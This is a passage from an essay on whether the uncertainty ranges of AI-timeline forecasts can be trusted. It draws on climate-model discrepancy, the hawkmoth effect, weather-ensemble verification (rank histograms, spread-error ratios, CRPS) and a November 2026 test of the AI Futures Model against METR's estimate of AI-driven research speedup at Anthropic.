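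*Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* (Hausfather et al., 2022) urged other researchers to do the same, because many studies still took a simple average of the models. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, called discussion of the CMIP6 average pointless because the selection of models was somewhat arbitrary, ignored their dependence on one another, and was still changing as centres submitted more. The hot models remain useful for some purposes. For example, a researcher can use one to study a world 3°C warmer and disregard the year in which the model reaches that temperature.

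The IPCC could make this correction because it had evidence about climate sensitivity that did not come from the models. AI forecasters have much less independent evidence. They have already used most of the available measurements, such as time horizons and estimates of uplift, to set the inputs, so a model's agreement with those measurements is weak evidence that its equations are right.

### A term for the model's own error

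Statisticians have a formal way to include the error in a model's equations. Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced it in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), and in simplified form it reads:

outcome = model(inputs) + discrepancy + noise

The discrepancy is the error that remains even with the best possible input values, and it can differ between situations. The noise covers measurement error and chance variation. An ordinary Monte Carlo forecast sets the discrepancy to zero in every run.

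Leaving it out also distorts the inputs. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) illustrates this with an imaginary machine that would turn each unit of effort into 0.65 units of work if it had no friction. The model ignores friction and treats work as effort times efficiency. Because friction takes a growing share as effort rises, fitting the model to 11 precise measurements gives an efficiency of about 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.001. The true value is dozens of standard errors away, and more measurements would only make the analyst surer of 0.56.

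Adding a discrepancy term prevents this false precision but raises another problem. The data constrain only the sum of the model's prediction and the discrepancy, and many combinations give the same sum. Suppose AI's time horizon doubled five times in the past 24 months. A model with a doubling time of six months predicts four doublings, so it fits the past exactly with a discrepancy of +1. A model with a doubling time of four months predicts six, so it fits equally well with a discrepancy of −1.

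The forecaster has to decide how the discrepancy will change over the next 48 months. If it keeps growing at its past rate, both models predict ten more doublings. If it stays where it is, the first model predicts eight and the second twelve, and their predicted horizons differ by a factor of 16. The forecaster can't use past data to choose between these possibilities, because they concern what the discrepancy does after the data end. The choice requires other information, such as a reason why the model's error should shrink over time or stay within certain limits.

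For Britain's official 2009 climate projections, known as UKCP09, the Met Office ran an ensemble of its own model with altered parameters. It then estimated the discrepancy between its model and the real climate from how far the model differed from those of other centres. Combining the two kinds of ensemble widened the ranges, but the estimate left out any error that all the centres' models share, because a shared error doesn't make the models differ.

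### Can a small error ruin the probabilities?

UKCP09 gave probabilities for areas as small as 25 kilometres across, up to the 2080s. The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and several colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such detailed figures. They argued that in a nonlinear system, a tiny error in the equations can make the probabilities worthless.

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith set out the argument in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), using a pond of fish. Let x be this year's population as a share of the most the pond can hold, and x′ next year's. An apprentice believes that:

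x′ = 4x(1 − x)

The true equation, in a slightly rearranged form, is:

x′ = 4x(1 − x) × (1 − 0.02 × (1 − 2x)²)

The correction lowers the next year's population by at most 2%, and from the same current population, the two predictions for the next year never differ by more than 0.005. From a starting population of 0.2, the apprentice predicts 0.640 for the first year, and the true figure is 0.635. For the eighth year, the apprentice predicts 0.40, but the true figure is 0.93.

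Running an ensemble doesn't show the apprentice that the forecast is wrong. Suppose the apprentice knows that the starting population is within 0.0001 of 0.2 and runs the model from many points in that range. In the eighth year all the runs fall between about 0.37 and 0.43, so the apprentice would assign almost no probability to what actually happens. In the betting games that Frigg and colleagues simulated, people who relied on the model's probabilities tended to go bankrupt.

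This sensitivity to the equations became known as the hawkmoth effect, named after the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting state. Weather forecasters can deal with the butterfly effect by sampling starting states, but sampling them with the wrong equation still gives the wrong distribution.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and his co-authors replied in two papers that the example proves much less than it seems to. In *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016), Winsberg and Goodwin objected that climate projections describe long-run statistics, and how these change as greenhouse gases build up, rather than the weather on a given day decades from now. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), by Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, addresses the mathematics. Theorems show that small changes to the equations of many systems alter the overall pattern of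 their possible paths. They do not establish that the paths end up far apart, or that this happens soon enough to matter, and one carefully chosen equation can't show that the problem is common.

The pond example supports the reply about long-run statistics. Over many years, the population averages 0.5 under the apprentice's equation and about 0.4975 under the true one. The small error in the apprentice's equation ruins the forecast for year eight but changes the long-run average by half a percent.

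So whether a small structural error invalidates a probability depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Frigg and colleagues still have a good case against very detailed local projections, where nobody has shown that the figures stay about the same when the equations change. The sensible response is to vary the equations and see how much the quantity of interest changes.

Unlike the chaotic fish pond, AI timeline models have quantities that mostly rise smoothly, and slightly different starting points give slightly different dates. But these models forecast when something first happens, and long-run averaging does not reduce errors in that date. Small differences between equations can also change the date greatly when a curve approaches a limit.

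The ceiling on automation is an example. In METR's simpler model, the share of research tasks that AI can do never reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding approaches 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite level of capability. When METR's formula gives 50%, the same formula with a 105% ceiling gives 52.5%, a difference nobody could measure today. When METR's formula gives 95.2%, the version with the higher ceiling gives 100%. In METR's model, human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining 4.8% of tasks, which gives each of those tasks 21 times as much labour. With the higher ceiling, no tasks still depend on humans, so something else, such as computing power, has to limit progress. Data from the first half of automation could fit both curves almost equally well.

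### Three anchors in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model now varies one part of its structure, because each forecaster mixes three ways, called anchors, of setting the effective compute that AC requires. The anchors are based on time horizon, coding uplift and the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks and was rising by about 15 points a year. For the revenue anchor, the forecaster guesses what yearly revenue a company would have when it first reaches AC, and the model finds the matching level of capability.

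The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and "somewhat encouraging". Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for each anchor before seeing the dates they implied, so had not consciously arranged the agreement. A fourth method also gave similar dates. Kokotajlo estimated that the world was moving at about 75% of the speed of the AI 2027 scenario, which implied AC in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the speed was really 60%. For these reasons, Kokotajlo's final forecast was slightly more confident than the model's.

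This has some merit, because the anchors draw on different records: test results, surveys of engineers, and company accounts. If METR's human testers are too slow, the time horizons are wrong but the revenue figures are not. Engineers may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that doesn't change what customers pay. Three methods with such different weaknesses could easily have given dates a decade apart, which would have been a reason for less confidence.

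But the anchors also have a lot in common. Each one only determines how much effective compute AC requires. The same equations and the same schedules for chips and staff then determine when a company reaches that amount, so a shortage of chips would delay all three dates. The measurements also come from the same few companies. One unusually good model from Anthropic can raise the longest time horizon, the uplift that its engineers report, and its revenue within a few months. If such a model is a temporary jump above the trend, all three anchors will give dates that are too early.

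The forecasters' judgement is another shared source of error. Nobody has seen a company reach AC, so the same person has to guess both the time horizon and the revenue that go with it. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before settling on its inputs. Kokotajlo's doubling time for uplift partly reflects colleagues' views, so his estimate is not fully independent of theirs.

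How much confidence should the agreement add? Suppose each anchor's date has an error with a standard deviation of two years:

| Correlation between errors | Typical gap between two anchors | Error of the average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.9 | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

The last two columns are standard deviations. Averaging three methods helps a lot if their errors are independent, but then the methods should usually disagree by years. If the errors are highly correlated, the methods will agree closely and averaging them will barely help. We would expect the close agreement that impressed Kokotajlo whether every method was accurate or they all shared a mistake, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

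Mixing the anchors doesn't fix this, because when their central dates are almost the same, the between-model term in the law of total variance is close to zero and the mixed forecast is about as wide as its components. To learn how much the structure affects the forecast, the project would have to vary something that all three anchors use, such as how automation translates into faster research.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used a METR report to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Although the model mixed three anchors, even the most aggressive of its three versions, Kokotajlo's, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

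The same update presents several new extrapolations to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and their dates cluster again. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. A method based on the uplift per extra point on the capabilities index gives July or December 2027, and self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028.

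These results are less independent than they appear. The December date assumes that the self-reported uplift figures behind the mid-2028 date are accurate. The research-taste method is a simplified form of the AI Futures Model. Much of the evidence also concerns a single company. The cluster of dates may still be in the right place, since a strong recent trend should show up in many measurements, but its narrowness is a poor guide to how far off it could be.

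### METR's simpler model as a check

METR's simpler model tests the AI Futures Model's structure better than another anchor would, because it changes the equations. It has 8 inputs, while the version of the AI Futures Model that Kwa wanted to simplify has 33. It drops the time horizon, the separate treatment of research taste, and any acceleration that does not come from automation or from growth in labour and computing power.

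In the larger model, changing only the input that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa removed the time horizon, thinking it too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that input precisely, and expected more direct measures, such as uplift, to give much narrower ranges.

Most of the other changes make progress slower in the simpler model. For example, AI can't compensate for a task it cannot do well by doing more of the other tasks, whereas the larger model allows a little of this substitution. One change makes progress faster, because more computing power can always make up for a shortage of labour in the simpler model, but only up to a point in the larger one. Kwa thinks this change hardly affects the date, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters.

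With all these changes, the median date for 99% automation of AI research still fell in 2032. The AI Futures Model's fast scenarios from about the same time had superintelligence arriving by around mid-2031. The two milestones are different, so their dates can't be compared exactly, but METR reasonably concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. Someone who distrusts the accelerating time-horizon curve, as titotal does, can drop it and still get a forecast of very capable AI in the early 2030s.

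This robustness covers only the parts where the two models differ. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and writes that none of the simpler model's components are new to AI forecasting. Some of the guesses behind its input ranges came from other timeline models. Its schedule for computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, and both models use the factor S^(1 − β). Climate researchers would call the simpler model a close relative of the AI Futures Model, and any error in the parts they have in common would affect both.

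Past data are of little use for checking either model's feedback loop. Kwa would have liked to run the simpler model on data from before 2026 but thought it unlikely to work, because AI automated so little research before 2025. As with the discrepancy term, the data available when Kwa wrote contained little evidence about the part of the model that matters most for the forecast.

Kwa also expects any reasonable timeline model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. No run includes such a wall. Suppose 95% of a model's runs reach the milestone before 2036, but a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a wall or deliberate slowdown that would delay it beyond that. The probability then drops to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Of the remaining 24%, 20 percentage points come from the forecaster's estimate, not the simulation.

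### Forecasts that move together

Agreement also extends beyond these two related models. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts of human-level AI from AI researchers, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved earlier. The median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 within a year. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's prominent model gave a median of about 2050 in 2020, and versions with newer data give about 2030.

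These forecasts agree much more on the shift towards earlier dates than on the dates themselves. They also use different definitions, and Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many others. Sarma and colleagues therefore rate the shift as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. They find the shift more convincing because it appears across independent methods. This argument is weaker because, as they also report, the field has few independent models or modellers, and forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives that can lead to correlated errors.

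Individual forecasters have also changed their minds in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, an online post from April 2026, tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts of when AI will be able to do most cognitive work. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts earlier. Nearly all the changes in 2025 were to later dates, and everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The post has to make approximations to put forecasts with different definitions and intervals on one chart, but reversals this widespread are hard to explain if the forecasters work independently. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

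Some of this shared movement is appropriate, because everyone who reads an important new result should respond to it, and those who respond correctly will move together. But they will also move together if the result is misleading or they all misinterpret it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Adding more of their forecasts to an average would have made it more stable but not much more accurate.

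Forecasters who adjust to one another's forecasts can also reduce the spread between them without learning anything about AI. The 2026 post treats other people's changes as evidence for changing its own forecast, which is sensible for one person. Suppose ten forecasters do this, and each publishes a date halfway between their private estimate and the group's average. The average and its error stay the same, but the published dates are half as far apart.

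## Testing a spread against outcomes: the methods of weather forecasting

When forecasters agree, only outcomes can show whether they are right or share a mistake. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day from thousands of places. Over about forty years, they have learned how wrong their spreads were, worked out why, and measured whether each correction helped.

### How forecasters build a weather ensemble

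A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because observations contain errors and leave gaps. In the 1980s the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) added random errors to the estimate, but the resulting forecasts stayed too close together, as Buizza and Richardson recall in *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*. American forecasters pooled forecasts started at different times over the previous two days. This worked reasonably well for predicting the weather more than about a week ahead, but for the next few days the oldest forecasts were too out of date.

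ECMWF's first regular ensemble, in December 1992, had 33 runs and a better choice of starting errors. Its designers calculated which small changes the model would amplify most over the next 36 hours, and added those to the starting conditions. The runs then moved apart at a rate similar to the growth of real forecast errors. At first the search covered the whole globe, but most of the changes it found were in the southern hemisphere, so in February 1993 ECMWF directed it to the northern hemisphere. In 1994 ECMWF lengthened the period from 36 hours to 48 to get more spread, and in 1996 it added a separate search for the southern hemisphere.

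All 33 runs used the same equations, as if the model were perfect. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties*, an ECMWF memorandum, explains that an ensemble sampling only the errors in the starting state has too little spread, even if it samples those errors correctly, because all its runs share the model's own errors.

Canada's weather service included model error from the start of its ensemble in 1995 by giving the runs different versions of the model's physics. At each time step, a weather model calculates how much processes such as cloud formation change the temperature, wind and humidity. In October 1998, ECMWF began to represent model error by multiplying these changes by random numbers, so one run might apply 1.2 times the calculated change and another 0.8 times. The spread increased throughout the forecast, most of all in the tropics, and the probabilities improved.

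Random terms can also damage a model. According to Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, the original version of ECMWF's random terms made very heavy rain (over 30 millimetres in six hours) about three times as common in the tropics as in the unaltered model. A later revision made such rain much less common and still produced more spread than before.

Leutbecher also describes a comparison of the ECMWF, American and Canadian ensembles in May and June 2002, using ten runs from each. All three spreads were too wide in the first days of the forecast and too narrow towards the tenth day. ECMWF's spread was the best match overall. ECMWF later revised its model's physics so that the runs moved apart faster. It could then reach the right spread after several days with starting errors 30% smaller, which removed the excess spread in the first days. The larger starting errors had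 apparently been making up for runs that moved apart too slowly, so the spread was about right at one point in the forecast and wrong at others.

To vary the whole model with little extra computing, Ziehmann (2000), in *Comparison of a single-model EPS with a multi-model ensemble*, treated the ordinary daily forecasts of four weather centres as an ensemble. Ziehmann compared it with ECMWF's ensemble of 50, using forecasts of air pressure patterns over Europe in the winter and summer of 1997. The average of the four was more accurate than the average of the 50 until the fourth day in summer and the fifth in winter. This may be partly because centres use finer grids for their main forecasts than ECMWF used for its ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble was better at indicating which forecasts to trust. Its spread had a correlation of up to about 0.6 with the size of the error on the third day in winter,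 compared with 0.4 for the four models, whose spread is a rough estimate because there are so few of them.

### Ten forecasts to test

The invented figures below illustrate the standard tests. Suppose an ensemble with four members (runs) forecasts the temperature in °C at one place on ten days, far enough apart to be independent.

| Day | Members | Outcome | Members below the outcome | Outcome minus ensemble mean | Variance of the members |
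|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 11, 13, 14 | 16 | 4 | +4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 13, 14, 15, 18 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 6, 9, 10, 11 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 15, 16, 18, 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 13 | 4 | +3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 16, 17, 18, 21 | 20 | 3 | +2 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 8, 11, 12, 13 | 7 | 0 | −4 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 12, 13, 15, 16 | 17 | 4 | +3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 11, 12, 13, 16 | 8 | 0 | −5 | 4.7 |
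| 10 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 10 | 4 | +3 | 3.3 |

No single row can show that the spread is wrong, so each test uses all ten.

### Coverage and rank histograms

Calibration has a simple meaning for an ensemble: the outcome should be exchangeable with the members, so that nothing but its label sets it apart from them. If we sort M members and the outcome by size, the outcome is then equally likely to be in any of the M + 1 positions. It lies outside the ensemble only if it comes first or last, so the range of the members should contain it in this share of cases:

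(M − 1) / (M + 1)

The same reasoning gave the range of six past data points a 5/7 chance of containing the next one. The range of four ensemble members should contain the outcome 60% of the time, and the range of ECMWF's present 51 members should contain it 96% of the time. For a Monte Carlo forecast with 10,000 runs, the figure is 99.98%, which is too close to 100% for a useful test. Testing a narrower interval, such as the middle 80% of runs, is more useful.

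In the table, the range contains the outcome on only three of the ten days (3, 4 and 6), or 30% of the time instead of the expected 60%. This could be bad luck, since a calibrated ensemble would get three or fewer hits in ten about 5% of the time. The chance of getting 30 or fewer hits in 100 independent forecasts would be less than one in a million. Hamill, a meteorologist who examined these tests, stresses that forecasts must be far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. For example, forecasts for ten neighbouring towns on the same day give hardly more information than a forecast for one of them.

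A rank histogram uses the same sorting but keeps more detail by counting how often the outcome falls in each position. The counts in the table, from below all the members to above them all, are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4. A calibrated ensemble would average 2 in each position. This U shape is the usual sign of an ensemble that is too narrow. A dome suggests one that is too wide, and a slope suggests forecasts consistently too high or too low.

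Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that these readings can be wrong. Suppose a model has the right spread but is too warm in winter and too cold in summer. Winter outcomes pile up at the low end and summer outcomes at the high end, so the histogram for the whole year is U-shaped. Separate histograms for the two seasons would slope in opposite directions, revealing the seasonal biases.

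A flat histogram can also mislead. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, describe one of Hamill's examples, in which forecasts are sometimes too high, sometimes too low and sometimes too widely spread. The biased forecasts add counts at the two ends of the histogram and the overly wide ones add counts in the middle, so the combined histogram is flat even though none of the forecasts is right.

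### Comparing spread with error

If an ensemble is calibrated, its spread should match the typical error of its mean. The comparison needs a correction for the number of members. Suppose the members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². The outcome then misses the centre of the distribution with variance σ². The mean of M members also misses the centre, with variance σ²/M. The gap between them therefore has a variance of σ² + σ²/M, which gives the rule:

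average squared error of the mean = (M + 1)/M × average variance of the members

Here the variance of the members is the usual estimate, which divides by M − 1. It averages 4 in the table, and the correction multiplies this by 5/4 to give 5. The average squared error is 11.4. Taking square roots, the spread is 2.2°C and the error is 3.4°C, a ratio of 0.66. Without the correction, the ratio would be 0.59, and the ensemble would look even worse than it is. With 50 members, the correction changes the ratio by only 1%.

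Bias raises the error and makes an ensemble look too narrow. If a calibrated ensemble with the same spread were 2°C too warm every day, its average squared error would rise from 5 to 9, and the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.75. Meteorologists therefore try to remove the average error before they compare spread with error. The ten errors in the table add up to zero, so bias isn't the cause here. Errors in the observations have a similar effect. If the thermometer in the example has an error with a standard deviation of 1°C, we should subtract its variance, 1, from the 11.4.

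Even with a ratio of 1 overall, an ensemble can be too wide on easy days and too narrow on difficult ones, for example if its spread never changes. Leutbecher therefore recommends grouping the forecasts by their spread and repeating the comparison in each group. In the table, the five days with a variance of 4.7 have an average squared error of 14.2, and the other five have 8.6. Ten days are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how an ensemble can be too narrow throughout and still have a wider spread on the days that are harder to forecast.

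### A score for the whole distribution

None of these tests rewards a forecast for being sharp as well as calibrated. Meteorologists combine the two in a single number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x. For an ensemble, this is the share of members at or below x. H, the curve a perfect forecast would have given, is 0 for x below the outcome y and 1 from y upwards. The score adds up the squared gap between F and H, and lower is better.

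On day 1 the members are 10, 11, 13 and 14, and the outcome is 16. Between 10 and 11, the forecast curve is at 0.25 when it should be at 0, which adds 0.25² × 1 = 0.06 to the score. The curve is at 0.5 between 11 and 13, which adds 0.5, at 0.75 between 13 and 14, which adds 0.56, and at 1 between 14 and 16, which adds 2. The total score is 3.1°C. On day 4, when the outcome is in the middle of the members, the score is 0.6°C.

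For a forecast of a single value, the gap between the curves is 1 from the forecast to the outcome, so the CRPS equals the size of the error. Ensembles and single forecasts can therefore be compared directly. The ensembles' CRPS averages 2.36°C over the ten days, while using each ensemble's mean as a single forecast would give an average of 3.0°C. Moving every member 50% farther from its ensemble's mean lowers the ensembles' average to 2.14°C, which confirms that these ensembles were too narrow.

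The CRPS is also a proper score, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. Leutbecher warns that tuning an ensemble to a score without this property can worsen its calibration.

### When the tests point the wrong way

Dirkson and Buehner, who work at Canada's weather service, show that an ensemble may need less spread even when it has a U-shaped histogram and too little spread.

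In their main example, real temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 1. The model exaggerates, so its members vary around normal with a standard deviation of 2. Any two members have a correlation of 0.9 over the whole set of forecasts, and so do any member and the outcome. For a large ensemble, these figures determine the spread and the error:

variance of the members on a given day = 2² × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4

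squared error of the mean = 1² + 0.9 × 2² − 2 × 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 1.0

The spread is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63, the error is 1, and the histogram is U-shaped. By the usual standards, this is clear underdispersion.

The main problem is that the ensemble exaggerates departures from normal. When it centres on 4 degrees above normal, the outcome averages only 2 degrees above, far outside the range of the members. Halving every member's departure from normal removes the exaggeration. This also halves the spread, but the error falls by more than two thirds, so the spread now matches the error.

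Someone who trusted the usual reading would instead add random noise to each member until the spread reached 1. The table compares the two repairs. Its last column concerns unusually high temperatures that really occur 5% of the time, and gives the average probability that the ensemble assigns to them:

| | Spread | Error | CRPS | Forecast chance of the 5% event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 21% |
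| Noise added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 22% |
| Departures halved | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 5% |

Adding noise gives the forecaster a perfect spread-to-error ratio, a flat histogram and a slightly better CRPS. But the errors are three times as large as they need to be, and the ensemble still predicts extreme heat more than four times too often. Comparing CRPS values would show how much better the other repair is, but only if someone thought to try it.

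Dirkson and Buehner explain why the spread test fails here. If there is no average bias, the corrected variance of the members minus the squared error is on average:

(σx² − σy²) − 2 × (Cxx − Cxy)

σx and σy are the standard deviations of the members and the outcomes around normal. Cxx is the covariance between two members, and Cxy is the covariance between a member and the outcome. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, both brackets are zero. But the test only requires the whole expression to be zero, so errors in the two brackets can cancel. With the added noise, the members' variance is 4.6, and the expression is (4.6 − 1) − 2 × (3.6 − 1.8) = 0, even though neither bracket is zero.

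They also found such cancellation in two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's 20-member global ensemble. Across much of the southeastern United States, the members varied too much from day to day, but the spread test gave a result close to zero. The rank histogram was also nearly flat once they had removed the average bias. Yet the ensemble predicted temperatures in the top 5% too often. This is one region in one season, and the error was much milder than in the constructed example, but the two tests would not have revealed it.

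The tests are still useful, especially when they show that the spread is larger than the error. In the cases Dirkson and Buehner examined, which assumed no average bias, the right correction then always reduced the spread. A finding that the ensemble is too narrow is reliable if the members vary as much over time as the outcomes do. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking whether members and outcomes have the same mean and the same variance over the whole period, and whether a typical member correlates as strongly with the outcomes as with other members. In the ten-day example, the variance is 14 for the members and 19 for the outcomes, so the members don't exaggerate the variation, and increasing the spread is the right response.

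Human forecasters can make the same mistake as the exaggerating model by overreacting to every piece of news. Their forecasts will often be far from the truth, so they will seem to need wider intervals. Reacting less would improve the forecasts more than widening the intervals would, and might even justify narrower intervals.

### Machine-learned weather models

Neural networks trained on decades of past weather now compete with conventional models and can produce large ensembles with little computation, but the extra runs don't ensure that an ensemble is calibrated. Pathak, Cohen and colleagues (2024) introduced a storm model in *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling*. They noted that generating many more members would take little computation, but left the calibration of the ensemble for later work.

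Researchers usually train a forecasting network by penalising the squared error of a single forecast. The network then learns to predict the average of the outcomes consistent with its input. Its single forecasts are good but too smooth, and running it again on the same input gives the same forecast. To get a useful ensemble, researchers have to add randomness to the network and score several of its forecasts together.

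McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) did both in *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*. They fed random noise into the network at every step and trained it on pairs of forecasts for the same day, mainly using a version of the CRPS that corrects for the number of members:

score = (|x1 − y| + |x2 − y|) / 2 − |x1 − x2| / 2

The score is zero if the outcome y lies between the two forecasts, x1 and x2, and otherwise it is the distance from y to the nearer forecast. If a network's forecasts are always nearly the same, its score is almost as large as its error. A network that scatters its forecasts too widely also does badly, because two independent forecasts often land on the same side of the outcome, and then both may be far from it.

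McGibbon and colleagues tested the network on 52 starting dates in 2020, a year excluded from training, with nine members per forecast. From the third day on, the spread was within 4% of the error for every quantity they tested, and the rank histograms were close to flat. If the nine members and the outcome are exchangeable, a single member's typical error should be √(2/(1 + 1/9)), or 1.34, times that of the ensemble mean. The measured ratio on the fifth day was within 1% of this value.

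A version of the network trained only on the CRPS produced too small a spread. Its spread-to-error ratio was 0.89 to 0.93 on the fifth day and fell to between 0.75 and 0.89 by the fifteenth. The CRPS scores each place separately, so it doesn't penalise a forecast whose temperatures are plausible everywhere but form an unrealistic pattern. The full version added a second ensemble score that compares patterns of every size, from continents down to single grid cells.

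Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, started with Aardvark Weather, an existing network that produces a single forecast directly from raw observations. They added noise to the part that turns observations into a starting state, to represent errors in the observations. In the part that steps the weather forward, they randomly switched off some of the network at each step to represent errors in the model. They then trained both parts further on the CRPS of the resulting ensembles.

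The spread-to-error ratio averaged 0.96 over six weather variables and the first ten days. The ratios for individual variables ranged from 0.92 for temperature near the ground to 0.97. At weather stations, the ensemble was somewhat narrower, with ratios between 0.80 and 0.97. ECMWF's ensemble had a ratio of 1.24 on the first day and just above 1 later.

Each ensemble combines seven versions of the starting state with seven runs from each, so Almeida and colleagues could use the law of total variance to separate the effect of observation noise from that of the noise representing model error. The observation noise alone would have given a ratio of 0.37 on the first day and 0.20 on the tenth. The model-error noise supplied 87% of the variance on the first day and 96% on the tenth. These shares probably overstate the role of model error, since training can make one kind of noise compensate for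 too little of the other. To check this, they trained the part of one version that steps the weather forward on starting states without noise, so that it could not learn to compensate. The observations' share of the first-day variance rose from 14% to 25%, which still left most of the spread to the model-error noise.

A ratio near 1 is weak evidence of accuracy. On the first day, Almeida and colleagues' ensemble had a CRPS 71% worse than ECMWF's, although its ratio was much closer to 1. The total spread may also barely change when information is missing. Removing the satellite instrument that mattered most to the forecasts raised the part of the variance due to observations by 66% to 84% over the first four days, but this part is so small that the total changed by no more than 4%.

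Rainfall several weeks ahead remains harder. The network in *SimCast-S2S* forecasts rain and snow for the third and fourth weeks, and its errors are larger than its spread, with U-shaped histograms across the tropics and elsewhere. Its designers trained it to turn random noise into realistic weather patterns, without an ensemble score. This training may partly explain the narrow spread, but it can't fully explain it, because ECMWF's conventional ensemble, which has random terms for model error, is also too narrow for these forecasts. McGibbon's and Almeida's teams provide better evidence for ensemble scores and model noise because they changed or separated those ingredients within one system. In both rainfall ensembles, wider spread still tends to go with larger errors, so the spread helps identify the riskier forecasts even though it is too narrow.

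The good results also depend on a large record. McGibbon and colleagues trained their network on more than 25,000 past days, each with a known outcome for the whole globe, and its calibration did not extend far beyond the kind of forecast it was trained to make. They also ran it three times from 1940 to 2025 with the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide, and compared each year's global average temperature with the real one. If the spread of the three runs were well calibrated, the real value would be above all of them in about a quarter of the years. It was above them considerably more often, and the runs varied too little from year to year. Changing the network's design did not fix this. They conclude that the spread isn't yet a measure of climate uncertainty, although the same network is well calibrated for next week's weather.

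## Testing AI forecasts against what has happened

AI forecasters have only a few years of measurements, far less data than the 25,000 past days on which McGibbon and colleagues trained their weather network, and they used most of it to build their models. The clearest test so far of a simulated AI forecast came in November 2026 and covered a single number at one company.

### The November 2026 miss

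Between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its AIs' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

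The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR settled on about 2 overall, and would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

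Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x from these figures. One way to get this is to attribute 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation converts METR's 1.3x and 3x to 1.2x and 2.4x.

The project's own forecasts were less than three months old. Fewer than 4% of runs of Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. This is a better test than most because the probability came straight from the simulation, without manual adjustment. The forecast was also too recent for a new law or a chip shortage to explain the error. The model was probably already wrong in August about how much AI was speeding up progress.

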